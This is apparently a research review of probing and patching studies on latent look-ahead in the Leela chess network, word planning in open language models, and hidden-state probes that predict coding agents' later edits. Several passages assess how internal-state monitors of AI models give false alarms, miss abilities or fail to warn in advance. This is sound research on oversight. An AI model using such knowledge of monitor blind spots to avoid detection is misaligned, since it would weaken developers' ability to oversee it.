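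Finally, Jenner and colleagues fitted a probe to find the third move. It takes the landing square of the first move from Leela's output and gives every square y a score:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_first)

Here h_y and h_first are the hidden states of the two squares, and U and V are fitted matrices. (The full formula adds a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking.) The probe predicts the square with the highest score. After layer 12, it predicted the landing square of the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. A second probe of the same kind finds the square the piece starts from.

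The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe can't be computing most of the correct answers by itself. But random weights are a fairly easy baseline to beat. A small network trained directly on the board would probably score above 15%, much as the 3×3 board probes beat the one-square probes in Sokoban. The 92% figure also applies only to difficult puzzles that have a single best line and that Leela solves.

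### The fifth and seventh moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to longer lines of play. The probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than on a random network. The seventh move is the player's own fourth, so the evidence for look-ahead extends far fewer moves than it did for the Sokoban agent, which had no opponent. The probes also found the fifth move in the line, which is the player's, more easily than the fourth, which is the opponent's.

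The mechanism depends on the type of puzzle. Head L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands elsewhere. It responds to that pattern at moves one to three, three to five or five to seven. It is also more active when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, is more active when the line doesn't. When the first three moves all land on different squares, no single head has a strong effect, so a monitor that tracked only L12H12 would miss much of the look-ahead in those positions.

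Cruz also looked for signs that the network compares different lines. Only 609 of about 4 million puzzles met the conditions for this test, which included having two first moves that Leela rated about equally. Patching the third move's landing square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line's first move. This would be expected if the network's evaluation of each first move depended on what could follow it, although some of the averages come from only a few dozen puzzles.

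Cruz accepts that these experiments can't show whether the network plans or recognises patterns that span several moves. A memorised pattern could include the squares that pieces will need later, so those squares would matter in patching too. The difference would matter for a forecast, because a general planning procedure should work in unfamiliar positions, while memorised patterns may not. Cruz suggests testing the network on positions absent from its training data, or on chess with slightly different rules.

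### Puzzles solved inside and failed at the output

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solves, because in the others it was unclear which line of play to look for. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied puzzles that Leela gets wrong. They read out a choice of move after each layer by skipping what the later layers would add and passing the hidden states to the part of the network that scores moves.

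Reading out moves this way at each layer gives a series of increasingly strong players. In a tournament between them, the rating rose from 351 for the input to 993 at layer 5, barely changed up to layer 10, and then climbed to 2,268 for the full network. On some puzzles, however, the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles.

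They collected 8,648 puzzles, using Jenner and colleagues' filters for difficulty. They also kept only puzzles where the full network gave each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% after the correct preceding moves. Nearly half of the puzzles end in checkmate, and about half of those are mates in two.

With so many intermediate layers to choose from, one could rank the right move first by luck, so Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect, exceeding the 95th percentile for a random square in 85.9% of the puzzles tested, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The probe found the third move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones, although for the forgotten puzzles it had to be given the correct first move because the network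 had chosen another.

These tests show that the network represents the right continuation, but not that look-ahead caused the network to rank the right move first. To test that, the researchers took 2,068 puzzles where patching had detected look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first at the second-to-last layer. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 removed the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for zeroing the other 4,095 weights and 5.8% for zeroing only the most active of those others. Also zeroing the corresponding weight in a second head raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a similar control.

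Look-ahead was therefore necessary for a good share of the intermediate solutions. The true share may be higher, because the information can travel by other routes. But for more than half of these puzzles, the experiment does not show whether the layer found the move by looking ahead or by simpler means.

### Why the right move loses

The forgotten solutions are mostly aggressive moves. In 87.3% of the puzzles the winning line involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network plays a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's last layers favour safe play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions.

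To measure this, they used an older chess program, Stockfish 8, to score features such as the safety of the player's king. For each layer they computed

preference = sum over moves of p(m) × (score after m − score before)

where p(m) is the probability the layer gives to move m. Suppose a layer gives 80% to a quiet move that improves king safety by 10 points and 20% to a sacrifice that reduces it by 30. Its preference for king safety is 8 − 6 = 2. Over 10,000 ordinary positions, early and middle layers leaned towards attack, and late layers increasingly towards safety.

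They then steered the hidden states at layer 13 to make the network put less weight on the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Steering in random directions recovered far fewer, so the effect comes from the particular direction. The network's training objective doesn't explain the mistakes either. The policy network is trained to copy the results of Leela's search, and on forgotten puzzles an average of 93.1% of that search's visits go to the correct move.

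The steering result is weaker evidence of hidden solutions than the 71.7% figure alone would suggest. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the network with the same steering solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so making the network more aggressive will fix some mistakes even where there was no solution to recover. The steering also made the network fail 129 puzzles it had previously solved.

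Jenner and colleagues also found signs of look-ahead in the value head, a separate output that estimates the chance of a win, though this estimate gives more mixed evidence of what the network has computed.

| | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast chance of winning before the move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Forecast after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

Before the move, the value head gives a low forecast for most of the wins that an intermediate layer has apparently found. Sandmann and colleagues explain that it forecasts the result of the moves the network is likely to play, and in forgotten puzzles the correct move gets an average probability of only 16.9%. The forecast therefore can't confirm that the network had found the win.

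### A false alarm or a hidden ability

Suppose a monitor raised an alarm whenever the correct move ranked first at an intermediate layer. On the general puzzle set, the full network fails about 1,140 of 10,000 puzzles, and Sandmann and colleagues' steering results imply that roughly 450 of these are forgotten puzzles. The monitor would therefore raise an alarm on about 40% of the puzzles that the network fails.

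All of those are false alarms as predictions of what the network will play. Many still correctly show what it can compute, though some will come from a single layer being right by chance.

For a developer worried about misuse, latent ability is usually the better thing to monitor, as it was for the image generators. The forgotten solutions are not hard to recover. The standard engine finds them with enough search, although the last layer's preference for safe moves slows the search. But search can succeed without any look-ahead inside the policy network, because it tries the correct move and evaluates the position that follows. Its success therefore shows that users can get the right move, but doesn't confirm that the monitor detected the reason.

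The monitor also requires known correct answers. Without them, an observer would see the top choice change from layer to layer but could not tell which choice was right. This is acceptable when testing a model on problems with known solutions, but it would be a serious limitation on a long task where nobody has worked out the best next step.

### Look-ahead during training

All of these experiments use fully trained networks, so "early" here means at an earlier layer while the network computes a single move. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several other Leela networks, but those networks differ in size and training generation and aren't checkpoints from a single training run. No published study appears to have tracked Leela's look-ahead through training. The nearest equivalent is Taufeeque and colleagues' work on the Sokoban network's weights.

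One advantage of chess over Sokoban for such a study is that chess puzzles come with a known best line, so the probe's labels would not depend on how the network plays. A warning would also require a probe that can find the correct continuation even when the network plays the wrong first move, and the forgotten puzzles show that this is possible.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) followed a network through training, using 21 checkpoints of an agent that learned Hex, a game in which two players take turns filling cells and the first to connect their two edges of the board wins. They probed the network for nine patterns taught to human players. One is the bridge, two pieces that a player can always join because if the opponent blocks one gap, the other stays open. The researchers also built positions in which the agent could win only by using a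 given pattern.

These probes detect patterns on the current board, not future moves, and Lovering and colleagues didn't test whether disrupting a pattern's representation changed the agent's play. The agent began to pass the tests about halfway through training. The most useful result for early warning is that it passed with search before its network could pass alone, which makes sense because training teaches the network to copy what search finds. A developer could therefore anticipate some of the network's later abilities by running the current checkpoint with search, without reading any hidden states.

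The score of the correct move also began to rise relative to the scores of other moves before the agent started passing the tests. This is another external signal, and it takes almost no compute to measure.

External signals can still mislead developers about which part of an ability is improving. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) followed models during reinforcement learning as they wrote out their search over candidate moves. The searches became broader, but their maximum depth stayed roughly flat, and the models still struggled with continuations that required deeper search. A developer who tracked only how much search the models wrote out could mistake a longer list of candidate moves for better long-range planning.

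## Language models that plan words in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, but its hidden states often contain information about tokens it has not written yet. Some researchers call this planning, while others use the term only if the information changes what the model writes before it reaches those tokens. The definition matters for early warning because a signal that also appears in models that don't plan will give false alarms.

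### Decoding later tokens from one hidden state

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun et al., 2023) tested how much one hidden state reveals about the next few tokens, using GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters. After "Madison Square Garden is located in", the model writes "New" and then "York". Pal and colleagues wanted to know whether the hidden state at "in" already contains "York".

Linear probes that read only a middle-layer hidden state predicted the token after next about 25% of the time, compared with 20.1% for a baseline that used only how often tokens follow each other. The best method transplanted the hidden state into a run on an unrelated prompt, optimised to bring out later tokens, and was right more than 48% of the time. But that run also received the tokens that GPT-J had written in between. To predict "York", for example, it had "New" as well as the hidden state, so its accuracy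 can't be attributed to the hidden state alone.

The test also used only places where GPT-J predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 26% where the model was less than 30% confident in that token and 95% where it was more than 90% confident. Text that is easy to continue is probably also easy to predict two tokens ahead.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) distinguishes two reasons why a hidden state might contain later tokens. In "pre-caching", the model computes something now because it will be useful later. In "breadcrumbs", the information that helps predict the next token happens to help predict later ones too. For example, the information that the arena is in New York helps predict both "New" and "York", so GPT-J's hidden state can contain both without pre-caching. The paper compared ordinary models with "myopic" ones, trained so that the computation at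 each position is optimized only for predicting the next token. It found little pre-caching in small models such as GPT-2, and more in larger ones.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the two explanations in Gemma 2, an open model from Google. It fitted linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which parts of the hidden state the maps relied on. At every distance, the maps relied less on the parts that showed the most pre-caching. At least in Gemma 2, most of the decodable information about future tokens seems to consist of breadcrumbs.

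### Reading a response before the model writes it

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small nonlinear probes to predict six properties of a whole response from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. The properties were the response's length, the number of steps in a maths solution, which of four animals would appear in a story, which of five answers the model would choose after explaining its reasoning, whether its answer would be correct, and whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts.

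The probes beat random guessing on all six, in eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also did much better than the models themselves did when asked to estimate the length or name the animal in advance. Within each model family, probes worked better on larger models, but across families, size did not reliably predict how well they worked.

Dong and colleagues tried to prevent one shortcut by choosing properties that the first token of the response doesn't reveal. But the prompt can still reveal these properties. For example, a question about why oceans matter to the global ecosystem calls for a longer reply than one about the capital of France, so random guessing is a weak baseline. Dong and colleagues treat successful decoding as evidence of planning and leave for future work whether the model uses the information.

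In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) tested this for the story animals. On Llama-3-8B, they got results similar to the original ones, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and, in every layer, replaced the hidden state at the end of one prompt with the hidden state from the other. If that state contained a plan that the model used, the story should have switched to the other prompt's animal. This happened in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and in most cases the animal didn't change.

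The intervention did not change the rest of the prompt, so earlier tokens may still have carried the same information. The result is evidence against a plan stored only at the last token, where the probes were applied. Hanna and Ameisen also point out that nothing in the stories led up to the particular animal. One story described "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could have followed "a small, curious".

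### Planning horizons and unused alternatives

A probe can learn part of the task itself, so Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, used a different measure. They compressed groups of hidden states into a limited set of codes. Then they calculated the mutual information between the code for everything the model had computed on the prompt and the code for the final hidden state behind each later token:

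I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

The sum runs over all pairs of codes. The result is zero if the two codes are independent, and 1 bit if each takes two values equally often and one determines the other.

Some experiments used small models trained on artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar, and the prompt's information about later states fell to about a fifth of its initial value by the tenth token. In another, the model read a list of connections between numbered nodes and had to write a path from node 1 to node 2. On short paths, the prompt contained more information about the second intermediate node than about the first, as it would if the model worked backwards from the goal. How far ahead a model computes therefore depends on what the task requires.

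Each path puzzle had two correct paths and a decoy that shared no nodes with them. For puzzles the model solved, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues measured how much information its hidden states held about the correct path it did not use, and divided that by the amount they held about the decoy. In models trained on ordinary next-token prediction, this ratio was 7.6 for four-node paths but only 1.45 for six-node paths, where accuracy was 60%. Training models to predict several tokens at once raised the ratio for six-node paths to 1.82 and accuracy to 85%.

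The hidden states therefore contain information about alternatives, but less as the path gets longer. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat mutual information as a direct measure of planning. The calculation can't show whether the model compares the two correct paths, or whether deleting one from its hidden states would change its answer.

### A decodable future without a plan

Hanna and Ameisen object to inferring plans from decoding alone. Suppose a model prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the model only has to add two each time. They therefore require a representation of a future word or concept that meets two conditions:

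1. Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later on.
2. Backward planning: the representation also causes the model to write a context that leads up to it.

In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", the hidden state at "Texas" may contain "Austin", and deleting that information may stop the model from writing "Austin", which would satisfy the first condition. The second condition fails because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was.

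Lindsey and co-authors (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They looked for features, which are components of the model's activations that each respond to one recognisable concept. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

Normally the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The last word changed, which meets the first condition, and so did the words leading up to it, which meets the second. The researchers also injected words unrelated to the rhyme, and in a sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time.

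In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) consider these examples persuasive but few, and point out that nobody outside Anthropic can reproduce them because the model is closed. Later studies therefore used open models. These come in several sizes, so researchers can also test whether studying smaller models can give early warning of what larger ones will do.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

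Hanna and Ameisen studied five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. A typical prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an", the model must already represent "accountant", or another word that begins with a vowel sound, before it writes the article. The correct article was "an" for 105 of the 458 prompts. A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77% of the time, so Hanna and Ameisen scored the two articles separately.

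| Model size | How often it wrote "an" when needed | Planning features on "an" prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Never | Few |
| 4B and 8B | Sometimes, and more often at 8B | Many when it succeeded, far fewer when it failed |
| 14B | Over 80% | Many in both cases |

Even the smallest models often completed the sentence with the intended noun when given the correct article, so the smaller models' main problem was not that they didn't know the word. In a second task, models had to choose "is" or "are" before stating how many animals were left. The small ones produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number and the wrong verb.

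To find planning features, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders. Each layer of a transformer includes a block called an MLP, which processes every position separately. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to reproduce the MLP's output from its input h, by way of a much longer list z in which most entries are zero:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Each entry of z is one feature, and the Qwen-3 transcoders have 163,840 features per layer. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most and the words it promotes. Hanna and Ameisen counted a feature as a planning feature if it was active at the word "is" and either it promoted the planned noun or at least five of the ten texts that activated it most contained that noun. In the 14B model, features for "accountant" activated other features that promote "an".

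They then changed these features. Setting them to zero on prompts a model had got right made it less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five on prompts it had got wrong made "an" much more likely, in the 4B and 8B models too. Boosting randomly chosen features didn't help. Neither change did much on prompts that called for "a", which the models usually got right already.

An "accountant" feature could raise the score of "an" directly, because the two words often occur together. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen repeated the intervention with all other features frozen. The effect was much weaker, and boosting the feature hurt as often as it helped, so a large part of the influence must pass through intermediate features. A model might also treat "an accountant" as one long word, which would require no planning. They consider this explanation much less plausible for "is 1 dog left", where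 they found similar results.

The "accountant" features don't seem to be specific to planning. They also represent the word in other contexts, so a monitor that looked only for active "accountant" features would raise an alarm on any text about accountants. Their connection to the choice of article ("a" or "an") makes them part of a plan.

### What the smaller models could have predicted

Suppose a developer had trained the four smaller models and wanted to know whether a 14B model would choose "an" reliably. The two smallest models give almost no warning, because they never write "an" when it is needed and few planning features are active.

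The planning features in the 4B and 8B models do give a warning, since boosting them corrects many of the models' errors. Like the image generators that could draw small blue circles before ordinary prompts worked, these models have more of the ability than a standard test shows. But the internal signal appeared at the same model size as the first successes. Both models already write "an" correctly on some prompts, and the 8B model does so more often than the 4B, so a developer could have plotted that success rate and expected further improvement without examining any features.

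The features are more useful for explaining why the mid-sized models fail. When these models wrote "a" by mistake, far fewer planning features were active than when they wrote "an". So at least part of the problem was that the models have a planning mechanism that doesn't always activate. This gives us a reason to expect the trend to continue that we wouldn't have from the success rate alone.

The developer couldn't have used the features to predict how large a model each task would require. The 4B model had the beginnings of a mechanism for both tasks, but models chose "is" perfectly from 8B and "an" reliably only at 14B. Instruction tuning also made models much better at "is" but slightly worse at "an".

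A third task, choosing between the Spanish articles "el" and "la", is roughly a case where the warning sign was absent. Few planning features were active, boosting them had little effect, and no model wrote "la" in more than 60% of the cases that called for it. This fits the idea that the features are necessary for reliable success, but it is only one failed task in one family of models. Hanna and Ameisen also examined all the sizes together, knowing which ones had succeeded, and nobody made a forecast from the 8B model before seeing the 14B results.

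### Rhymes without much preparation

The article "an" comes immediately before the noun, so choosing it requires very little foresight. Hanna and Ameisen therefore gave the Qwen-3 models the first lines of 985 couplets to complete. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when matching vowels also counted as a rhyme.

The larger models mostly worked out the rhyme near the end of the second line, and showed little sign of preparing for it when they began the line. Features that detect an approaching line ending made the models attend back to the end of the first line, where features for the rhyming sound were active. Those sound features then became active in the second line and made a rhyming word more likely.

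To test whether models plan ahead, Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of a couplet's first line and added strongly amplified ones from another couplet. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is fairly high given that they rhyme at most 60% of the time without interference.

To test for backward planning, Hanna and Ameisen took lines that the models had written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the model supply it again while they steered it towards the new rhyme. If the model had written the steered lines to prepare for the new rhyme, it should have produced that rhyme more often from them. Steering did change the middle of the line, and in the larger models it changed it more than random sampling would. But the models produced the new rhyme about equally often from both kinds of line, so the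 changed words didn't lead up to it any better than the original ones.

The models showed hints of planning over shorter distances. In a few couplets, a feature for "night" became active early enough to produce the phrase "in the night". When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features while models continued children's stories, the larger models more often adapted their wording to the target word. Even for the 14B model, only about 10% of outputs contained the target word, prepared for it and stayed coherent.

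These negative results apply to models with up to 14 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Claude 3.5 Haiku passed a similar test, and Hanna and Ameisen describe Claude as vastly larger and more competent. Its size or its training may explain the different result.

### Information that most models don't use

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared what probes could decode with what the models causally used, in three model families of up to 70 billion parameters. They first fitted probes to predict the rhyming word from the hidden state at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote it. Probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better on ordinary text than a baseline using only word frequencies, but did far better on couplets.

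They then measured how much more accurate a probe was at the line break than at the first token of the second line. In Google's Gemma-3 models, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8B but clearly positive in the largest models. Someone who looked only at the probes would conclude that models in all three families become able to plan rhymes as they get larger.

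To test whether the models used this information, Ma and Rui took pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in different words, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the model on the first prompt, replaced its hidden states at one position with those from the second prompt, in all layers at once, and counted how often the model then rhymed with "fear".

| Model | Patch at the rhyme word | Patch at the line break |
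|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B used the information at the line break. In that model, around layer 30, the influence on the rhyme moved from the rhyme word to the line break, and five attention heads carried most of it. The other models relied on the rhyme word itself throughout. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the difference at the line break is too large for the small sample to explain.

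Both probing and patching fail as warnings across model sizes. If a developer had treated a clearly positive probe gap as an alarm, it would have gone off in all three families, although only one used the information at any size tested. In Gemma-3, it would have gone off at 1B, while the model that used the information was 27 times larger. Larger Qwen or Llama models might still develop the mechanism, so those alarms could be premature rather than false. Patching gave no false alarms but also no advance notice, because its result in Gemma-3 was 0% at 12B and 67% at 27B.

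Even a correct forecast here would have predicted an internal change, not a new ability, because the other models can also rhyme, by looking back at the first line when they need to. Ma and Rui didn't test whether the information at the line break in Gemma-3 27B affects the words before the rhyme, so the model has been shown to meet only the first of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions.

### The case for planning in small models

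Maar and colleagues reach a much more positive conclusion, reporting implicit planning in all 23 open models they tested, from 1 to 32 billion parameters, although their definition also requires forward and backward planning. For each pair of rhyme sounds, they averaged the hidden states at the end of many first lines with each sound, then used the difference between the two averages to steer the model from one rhyme to the other. In most models, steering produced the target rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed.

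The researchers steered at either the last word or the line break, choosing the position and layer that worked best. According to Ma and Rui, the last word worked best in most of these models. Changing that word's hidden state is much like changing the word in the prompt. A model that attends to that word only when it generates the rhyme would respond the same way, so successful steering at the last word is weak evidence that the model had chosen a rhyme in advance.

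Maar and colleagues' test for backward planning is harder to dismiss. They removed the last word of the second line and asked the model to complete that line without seeing the first. In every model, the completion fitted the original rhyme more often than chance. If the model had originally written the line without regard to its ending, the words before the ending shouldn't favour that rhyme.

A shared topic could produce part of this effect, though. A first line that ends in "light" may lead to a second line about the night sky, whether or not the model planned the rhyme. Steering different runs from the same first line controls for that line's topic, but the average hidden state for words like "light", "night" and "bright" may encode their shared meaning as well as their sound. A cleaner test would use groups of rhyming words that have nothing else in common.

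The choice of models may explain some of the remaining disagreement. In Ma and Rui's experiment, patching the rhyme word redirected the rhyme 15% of the time in Qwen3 1.7B, but 37% in Gemma-3 1B and 59% in Llama-3 1B. Small Qwen models are unusually weak at this task, so a size threshold measured on Qwen3 may be too high for other model families.

### Planned and improvised code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) defines planning causally but is less strict about preparation. A feature counts as a plan if it promotes a future token and if suppressing it early changes the next token, changes at least one token on the way to the target, and removes the target from the output. The changed tokens need not have made the target more likely. This matters for the steered couplets from the larger Qwen-3 models, where the middle words changed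 without leading up to the new rhyme.

| Study | Requirement for the words before the target | Main result on couplets |
|---|---|---|
| Hanna and Ameisen | They must lead up to it | Little backward planning up to 14B |
| Maar and colleagues | They must make it more likely | Planning in all 23 models |
| Nainani and colleagues | At least one must depend on the plan | None in Gemma-2-2B |
| Ma and Rui | None | Line break used only by Gemma-3 27B |

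Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so Nainani and colleagues concluded that the model had improvised. The couplet is good, and a reader couldn't tell from it that Gemma had worked differently from Claude.

The researchers found more planning in code. They examined 60 short programming problems that the instruction-tuned model had solved, and could classify 24 of them, 13 as planned and 11 as improvised. One problem required sorting a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. When the model was about to write a comma, it already had an active feature for the "1" that would select that item eight tokens later. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its tests.

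The base version of the same model solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, the chance that all six would be planned ones is about 1.3%. The base model still planned in at least two of the problems it failed. In one, it had features for both the correct token and a wrong one, and suppressing the wrong token's feature led it to the correct formula. In the other, it planned only for the wrong token.

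Of these studies, this one comes closest to providing a warning during training, since some of the planning existed before instruction tuning made it reliable. But the presence of a plan alone would have predicted success poorly, because the base model also planned for wrong answers. The method also requires the finished output, which determines which future tokens to look for. Nainani and colleagues suggest that a live version could look for features that promote words absent from the prompt, but they have not built one.

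### From a word to a task

The planning distances are very short. The article comes one token before its noun, and the rhymes and the sorting example each span about eight tokens. An agent that works on a codebase for hours writes many thousands of tokens and must choose subgoals, keep track of them and change them when a test fails. None of these experiments requires a model to revise a plan in response to new information.

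Single words are also unusually easy to look for, as is the colour blue in the image generators. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that similar methods could start from a more general action, such as refusing a request, if researchers can first find a corresponding direction in the hidden states. Agents can also write their plans down, so a model could get much better at long tasks with little change in its latent planning, and a monitor for latent planning would miss the improvement.

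Progress on one kind of word planning doesn't seem to predict progress on another. Hanna and Ameisen found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and they expect models to learn such abilities piecemeal, starting with those that reduce training loss the most. The 14B model's success with "an" would have wrongly suggested that it also prepared its rhymes.

Hanna and Ameisen also suggest why backward planning might be slow to develop. During pretraining, a model that fails to predict "an" still receives "an" from the training text before it has to predict "accountant", so the mistake doesn't affect its later predictions. In reinforcement learning, a model continues from its own output, so a badly chosen word affects what it writes next. If they are right, planning may develop faster when developers train models as agents. Testing this would require measuring the same features at checkpoints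 throughout reinforcement learning, whereas these studies compared finished models.

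## Coding agents whose hidden states predict later edits

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read files, edit code and run tests, often over dozens of steps. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) reports that probes fitted to the hidden states of two such agents can predict properties of the program up to about 25 steps before the agent writes it. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses some of the same runs, and its results suggest that much of this signal may reflect how hard each task is.

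### Four properties of a changing program

The agents used two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They attempted 1,231 software tasks up to ten times each, for a total of 22,714 runs. Of these tasks, 500 were repairs to Python projects from the SWE-Bench Verified benchmark, and 731 were tasks in several languages from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. The median run lasted 52 steps and 36,000 tokens but contained only two edits to the code.

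After every edit, Silva and colleagues saved the program and checked four yes-or-no properties. They then fitted linear probes to read each property of the current program from the model's hidden states. The table gives the AUROC at the best of five layers.

| Property | True if | Laguna (Verified / Pro) | Qwen3.6 (Verified / Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-formedness | The program parses or compiles | 0.57 / 0.78 | 0.59 / 0.74 |
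| Full correctness | It passes the benchmark's tests | 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.83 |
| Partial correctness | Fewer tests fail than at the start | 0.71 / 0.72 | 0.81 / 0.84 |
| Regression | A test that passed at the start now fails | 0.68 / 0.75 | 0.72 / 0.79 |

The training and test data had no tasks in common, and probes fitted to shuffled labels scored 0.50. Qwen3.6's probes for full correctness scored 0.77 and 0.78 when fitted to one benchmark and tested on the other, so their accuracy can't depend only on features of particular codebases.

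These controls don't rule out that a probe scores well just by detecting whether the agent has edited anything yet. Until the first edit, the program is still the original one, so full correctness, partial correctness and regression are all false in every run. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of the hidden states come before the first edit, and half of the later ones belong to a correct program. Two-thirds of the negative cases then come before the first edit, and the detector ranks them below every positive case. The other third tie with the positive cases, and ties count half, so the AUROC is 2/3 + 1/6 = 0.83. A probe could therefore score this high even if the model doesn't represent whether its code works. Comparing the probes with a classifier given only the step number and the number of edits so far would show how much of their score this explains.

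The probe's predictions of well-formedness on Pro may have an even simpler explanation. It might be detecting the programming language, since code in some languages fails to compile more often. The probe already scores 0.76 at Laguna's first layer, which has done very little processing, compared with an eventual 0.78.

### Up to 25 steps ahead

To test for look-ahead, Silva and colleagues labelled each hidden state with the property that the program would have k steps later. They fitted a new probe for each k from 0 to 50 and left out the last 50 steps of every run, so that all the probes used the same hidden states. For full correctness in Laguna's runs, the best layer gave approximately these scores:

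| Steps ahead | Verified | Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| 25 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| 50 | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The score falls steeply over roughly the first 25 steps, then levels off slightly above chance. Silva and colleagues call the distance over which prediction works the agent's "latent programming horizon". This horizon doesn't end sharply at 25 steps, since prediction on Pro is still clearly better than chance at 50.

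Leaving out the last 50 steps of each run lets runs near the 100-step limit dominate the result. Only 12,183 of the 22,714 runs were long enough to include, and a run of 55 steps contributes only its first five. A second analysis, which looked no more than 15 steps ahead and kept at least 90% of the runs, found the same early decline.

Part of the probe's apparent ability to predict comes from how the labels work. A label stays the same until the next edit, so the program "k steps later" is often the current program. If two edits fall at random in a run of 52 steps, about 65% of ten-step windows and 27% of 25-step windows contain no edit. A probe that detected only whether the current program is correct would therefore seem to predict the future, and its score would fall as k grew, much as the measured curve does over the first 25 steps.

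The plateau needs another explanation, because an agent will usually have changed the program within 50 steps. Task difficulty is an obvious candidate. It stays the same at every step, so a probe that detects it keeps a small advantage however far ahead the probe predicts.

### Pooled and within-task AUROC

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues use two repairs to Django, a Python web framework, to show how well a predictor can do from task difficulty alone. The same agent attempted each repair ten times, failing the first once and the second nine times. A predictor that never looks at a run could give every attempt at the first repair a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9.

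Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful ones gives 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failed run comes from the hard task and the successful one from the easy task, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In 18 pairs, both runs come from the same task, so they tie and each pair counts as half. In the last pair, the failed run comes from the easy task and the successful one from the hard task, so the predictor ranks them incorrectly. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90.

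This is the pooled AUROC, which compares runs from all tasks together. The within-task AUROC uses only the 18 pairs from the same task, and here it is exactly 0.50. The predictor can tell which task is harder but not which attempt will fail. The two scores are related by

pooled = w × within + (1 − w) × cross

where "cross" is the AUROC for pairs from different tasks and w is the share of pairs that come from the same task. In the Django example w is 0.18, but it shrinks quickly as tasks are added. For Laguna's runs on the 500 tasks in Verified, w is only 0.00068. If a monitor that ranked same-task pairs at random learned to rank every one of them correctly, its pooled AUROC would rise by only 0.0003.

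Splitting the data so that no task has runs in both the training and test sets doesn't solve this problem, because a probe can learn general signs of difficulty from one set of tasks and detect them in another. A probe that carries over from one benchmark to the other could be relying on the same signs.

### The same runs, scored within tasks

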